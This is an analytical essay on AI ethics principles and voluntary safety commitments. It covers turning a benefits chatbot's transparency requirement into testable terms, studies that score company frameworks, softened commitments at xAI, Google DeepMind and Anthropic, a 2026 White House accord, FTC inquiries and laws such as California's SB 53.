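### Making "transparent" testable

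Suppose a city's benefits office uses a chatbot to answer questions about housing benefit. The chatbot does not decide claims, but people who read that they don't qualify may never apply. The office's policy contains the sentence "The system shall be transparent." The table turns that sentence into a requirement that a tester could check, and lists the value choice at each step. The office's numbers are invented.

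| What the office decides | Requirement so far | Value choice |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | The system shall be transparent to people asking about their own benefits | Claimants come before auditors, journalists and taxpayers |
| Purpose | It shall help them notice and challenge a wrong answer | Preventing lost income matters more than building trust in the office |
| Content | Every answer about entitlement shall cite the official rule it relies on, state that a machine wrote it and that it is not a decision, and explain how to reach a member of staff | Claimants do not need the model's name or its training data |
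| Form | It shall do so in plain words and in the language of the question, for the city's six most common languages | Speakers of other languages get less, because the office will not pay for more |
| Pass mark | In 500 test conversations in each language, at most 16 answers may fail | The office will tolerate failures in up to 5% of answers |

The content step requires an official rule instead of the model's own explanation because a model can give a plausible reason that played no part in producing its answer. A claimant can look up the rule and compare it with her circumstances, and the tester can check the citation against the rulebook.

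The pass mark of 16 comes from statistics. If the true failure rate were 5%, testers would expect about 25 failures in 500 conversations, and would see 16 or fewer less than 5% of the time. A chatbot that passes therefore probably has a failure rate below 5%. But the office has to judge whether 5% is acceptable. If the chatbot answers 1,000 questions about entitlement a day, a 5% failure rate means that 50 answers a day lack something the office thought people needed. With a limit of 1%, the same test could allow only one failure, and the office might have to delay the launch or buy a better model.

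"Plain words" still has borderline cases, so the office would need a reading test or a panel of claimants. A chatbot can also cite the right rule but misread it, so accuracy needs a separate requirement.

The choice of audience has the largest effect. An official who put auditors first might have written: "The office shall store every conversation for six years, where the chatbot cannot alter it, and give auditors access within two working days." This is also a reasonable reading of "The system shall be transparent", but the two requirements are so different that a chatbot could meet either one and fail the other. Even a unanimous city council vote for the original sentence would not show which requirement the council wanted.

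It therefore matters who makes the choices. *From AI ethics principles to practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) proposes a method for military AI in which an independent ethics board, with members from several stakeholder groups, makes them. The board decides how detailed its description of the system's life, from design to use, needs to be. It then interprets the principles to extract requirements for each stage, and sets criteria for balancing principles that conflict. A benefits office could use a smaller version of this method, with claimants on the board. The members would still disagree about some choices, but the supplier would no longer make those choices alone while writing the software.

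### Naming a system that the principle rules out

A quick way to test whether a principle has any content is to name a system that it rules out and that somebody would want to build or buy. A principle that rules out only systems nobody wants, such as a chatbot designed to insult every customer, doesn't change what anyone builds or buys.

"AI should benefit people" rules out almost nothing, because almost every product benefits at least the people who sell it. The EU's ban on social scoring rules out a system that a government might well want. The benefits office's requirement also rules something out, namely a chatbot that tells people they do not qualify without citing a rule.

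A principle that forbids too much is as easy to ignore as an empty one. The Rome Call says AI "must be understandable to all". Read literally, this rules out nearly every modern chatbot, including those of Microsoft, which signed the Call and evidently did not read it that way.

The test works best when two people who want different things, such as a supplier and a claimant, answer separately. If both name the same system, the principle probably means something definite. For "AI systems should treat all people fairly", the supplier might name a tool that uses race to adjust scores, and the claimant might name one that rejects twice as many people from one ethnic group. They would then know what they disagree about, which they could not have learned from both supporting fairness.

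A bad principle can still pass the test. For example, a rule that banned the benefits chatbot from answering in Arabic would pass easily.

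## Whether agreed principles change what companies and governments do

Even a principle that clearly rules something out may not stop anyone from building it. A company can publish a safety principle and carry on as before, or it may already have planned to do what the principle requires. To show that the principle changed what the company did, researchers need evidence that it would otherwise have acted differently. That is much harder to get than evidence that the company's conduct matches the principle.

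### Six routes from text to conduct

| Route | How it could work | What would show that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own choices | Staff follow the principle, or managers make it a condition for releasing a product | A company delays, changes or drops a product, and its records give the principle as the reason |
| Reputation | Recruits, customers or journalists favour companies that keep the promise | Rivals adopt the practice after losing people or business over it |
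| Purchasing | A buyer writes the principle into contracts, as US agencies did with political neutrality | A vendor changes its product or loses a sale |
| Outside audit | An auditor checks the company against its own text | Auditors find faults, and the company fixes them |
| Liability | A regulator treats a broken promise as deceiving customers | An order or fine based on the promise |
| Adoption into law | Legislators copy the text or require what it describes | Matching wording, or a legislative record that names the source |

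Evidence about whether reputation affects what companies do comes mostly from people with a stake in the matter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes asking recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that those companies then became much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Outsiders cannot check this account because it does not name the companies or practices.

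Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of promises about dangerous capabilities, in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with encouraging both. That is plausible, but governments were also pressing companies for such frameworks at the time, and Google DeepMind published its own only days before companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish them.

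### An experiment with a code of ethics

The simplest way for a principle to work is for employees to read it and behave differently. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional association. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience.

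Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers randomly chose 78 of them to see the ACM code and told the other 90 only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then responded to 11 short scenarios, most of them based on real questions that programmers had posted online. For each one, they chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

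Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cheated on emissions tests. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not.

The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, because a study with two groups of about 50 people would fail to detect a true difference of 20 percentage points nearly half the time. The control group had also received a reminder about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a vague one. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and two that found no significant effect.

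Knowing about a real case may matter more than knowing a rule. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would have written the cheating software. But these students may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as already being more interested in ethics.

The result applies best to a company that publishes its principles on a website and relies on staff to read them. It is weak evidence about a company that does more. Participants made hypothetical choices alone, with no manager, deadline or penalty. A company can punish employees who ignore the rules and give someone the power to stop a launch.

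### Scoring the promises of 2023 and 2024

Two teams have scored companies on their promises to governments. In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on safety testing, security and public trust. Apple joined them in 2024. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from frontier models.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored what companies had publicly reported doing by the end of 2024 to meet the 2023 commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks that followed the Seoul summit.

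| | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What the team scored | Public evidence of companies' actions | The text of their frameworks |
| Companies | 16 | 12 |
| Criteria | 30, each yes or no | 65, each from 0% to 100%, with different weights |
| Typical score | Mean of 53% | Median of 18% |
| Range | 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI) | 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic) |
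| A particularly weak area | Protecting model weights from theft, 17% | Looking for previously unknown risks, where nine companies scored 0% |

The scores do not show that companies got worse, because the two studies used different standards. Wang and colleagues gave a full point for any adequate step. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Stelling and colleagues used a much stricter standard, based on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices.

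Some high scores on the White House commitments mean little. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because half of them did not make models that produce either. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but doing so also helps advertise the models. By contrast, only OpenAI and Anthropic had a qualifying arrangement for sharing information with the government.

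A low score may also be misleading, because Wang and colleagues counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A company could protect its model weights very well, keep the details secret from thieves, and still score zero. Eleven companies scored zero on the commitment to protect weights, and outsiders can't tell which had weak security and which just didn't publish the details. The paper's results section gives the average score for this commitment as 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies average 17%, the figure in its abstract.

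The score also cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better. If so, companies earned some of their points for things they would have done anyway. A report from each company before it signed, and another six months later, would have helped to separate the effect of the promises from what companies would have done without them.

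All 12 companies' Seoul frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. They used words such as "severe" without explaining what would count as severe. The median score for planned protections against losing control of a model was 6%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the weakness therefore came from choice rather than a lack of known methods.

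Stelling and colleagues scored only what the frameworks contained, so a company with good practices but a sparse framework would score badly. They work for SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. At least six companies had promised to publish a framework but had not, including Mistral, which later signed the Paris Declaration of November 2026.

### When companies soften their wording

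Two companies changed their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them. In February 2025 xAI promised to have outsiders test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August it had dropped the promise of outside testing and wrote only that it "may notify" law enforcement. Between those dates, it released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on test results, although it had promised to share such results.

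Google DeepMind made similar changes. One version of its framework stated that the argument for a model's safety "will be updated" as new evidence arrived, and the next version changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary". The newer version also let the company justify a release by comparing the added risk with the risk from competitors' models. If several companies adopt this rule, one company's lower standard gives the others a reason to lower theirs.

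Neither company clearly explained the changes. Some may have been sensible corrections, and a company may tighten its internal practice while simplifying its public text. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their frameworks, which should make it easier to tell whether a change corrects a framework or weakens it.

### Google's change of principles

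Google published its AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. That October, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required government certifications.

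This is unusually good evidence that a principle affected a decision, though Google might have withdrawn over the missing certifications alone. The list was also specific enough to rule out paid work.

In February 2025 Google removed the list. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, justified the new principles by citing global competition for AI leadership. They argued that democracies should lead and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. In the new text Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but it no longer rules out weapons. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google one of four AI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

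Google's stated reasons, which concern the world outside the company, are a real argument for some military work. They do not explain why it had to drop the whole list, including the limit on surveillance. Google removed the list before taking the contract, which suggests that the old wording was at least an embarrassment. But the company could delete the list without asking the employees whose protests had led to it.

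### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if a model passed a capability threshold before the stronger safeguards were ready. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a version that does not commit the company to pause unilaterally.

The company gave three main reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not claim that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Second, governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest safety levels alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protecting weights from the most capable governments was "currently not possible".

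If the required safeguards were impossible, Anthropic's promise not to continue without them would have required it to stop. The company therefore withdrew the commitment before the point when keeping it would have been hardest. The promise was never unconditional, because the earlier policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones.

Anthropic has replaced the old commitment and now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also publishes safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". It publishes risk reports every three to six months, which outsiders review in some circumstances.

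Critics gave Anthropic some credit for openness. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considered it better to break commitments officially than silently, but concluded that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments". In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research centre, also preferred honesty to promises that a company won't keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

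Anthropic says it developed filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons in order to meet the requirements of its old policy. It has used them since May 2025. This is the best available example of a company's written promise leading to a new safeguard, although the only evidence is the company's own account.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, after the promise had ended, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking. Amodei added that the delay could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January. A company can therefore delay a model without having promised to do so. But outsiders have no agreed condition for judging whether six weeks is enough, which the old thresholds were meant to provide.

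### The White House accord and its deadlines

While these promises were weakening, another set became more specific. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

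- controls on what models can do, including measures to stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives reports from the teams and auditors.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves". Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

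It originally had no deadlines either, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

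Dates make a promise much easier to check. On 1 January a journalist can ask all six companies for the name of their auditor, and a refusal to answer would be informative. However, Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire a firm on time and still have no audit a year later.

The auditors also need something definite to check. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) compares grading a company directly on its commitments with first turning them into specific controls. Direct grading leaves a lot to interpretation. If a company promises to "limit access to model weights", for example, two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether it has done so. If the control is that two named managers must approve every request, an auditor can take 50 requests from the log and count the approvals. But counting approvals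 will not show whether the managers approve everyone. New York City's audits of hiring tools had similar weaknesses, even though they were required by law.

### Broken promises and consumer law

In the United States, a voluntary statement can have legal consequences if it misleads customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices even without a law about AI.

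Privacy policies are the precedent for holding companies to voluntary statements. In 1998 most American websites had no legal duty to publish one, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused GeoCities, a popular web host, of misleading users about what it did with their information, and the company settled. Facebook settled a similar case in 2012 and agreed to an order about its privacy practices. In 2019 it paid $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating that order.

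The FTC may now be starting to do the same with AI safety. In October 2026 it confirmed it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs models.

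A subpoena is only a demand for information, so these inquiries do not show that either company deceived anyone. But they give the companies a reason to compare their public statements with their conduct. A claim that the company tests every model before release carries more risk than a vague statement like "we care about safety", which a court is unlikely to treat as a factual claim.

This gives lawyers a reason to recommend vaguer principles. The FTC's power over unfair practices reduces the problem somewhat, since a practice can be unfair even if the company promised nothing. A better remedy is a law that requires companies to make the specific statement, so they cannot avoid liability by staying silent.

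### From voluntary text to statute

The clearest trace of a voluntary text in American law is the definition of AI in *15 U.S.C. § 9401*. The statute defines AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The OECD used the same words in its 2019 Recommendation, which the United States had adopted. Congress passed the definition as part of a law on AI research that took effect in January 2021. The OECD has since revised its wording, but the statute has not changed.

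This shows that legislators reuse agreed texts, but a definition does not oblige anyone to make AI fair or transparent. California's SB 53 matters more because it requires large developers to publish the kind of framework that companies promised at Seoul. Legislators noted in the bill's findings that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently. Stelling and colleagues point out that the law's fines also apply to a company that violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

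Anthropic also says voluntary frameworks helped inform New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice. A company benefits from claiming that its policy inspired a law, but in California the sequence of events and the California findings support the claim.

### Do principles delay regulation or prepare it?

Recent events in the United States give some support to Metzinger's charge that companies use ethics to delay regulation. In 2023 companies said they intended to keep their commitments to the White House until regulation covered the same issues, but no such federal regulation followed. Three years later, five of those companies signed another voluntary accord, again promising outside checks on their models.

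The administration presented the accord as an alternative to regulation. At its launch, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

This does not prove that the pledges caused the delay. An administration that already opposed new AI rules would probably not have introduced them even if the companies had refused to sign. Better evidence would be a legislator who stopped supporting a bill because of a pledge. The accord leaves room for later legislation, and Amodei has since proposed a federal law with mandatory testing, audits and limits on the pace of development.

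The evidence that voluntary texts prepare the way for regulation is stronger, because it includes laws. SB 53 followed the companies' frameworks, and the EU banned social scoring after its expert group had first dropped and then revived the idea. But in both places, legislators wanted a law. Legislators who want one can take wording from voluntary texts and use them to show that a requirement is workable, while governments that don't can present the same texts as an alternative to legislation.

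A law based on company promises may be weaker than one written from scratch. SB 53 goes further than the Seoul promises, but companies still write most of their own safety rules. A company whose framework consists largely of things it "may" do runs little risk of being fined for breaking it.
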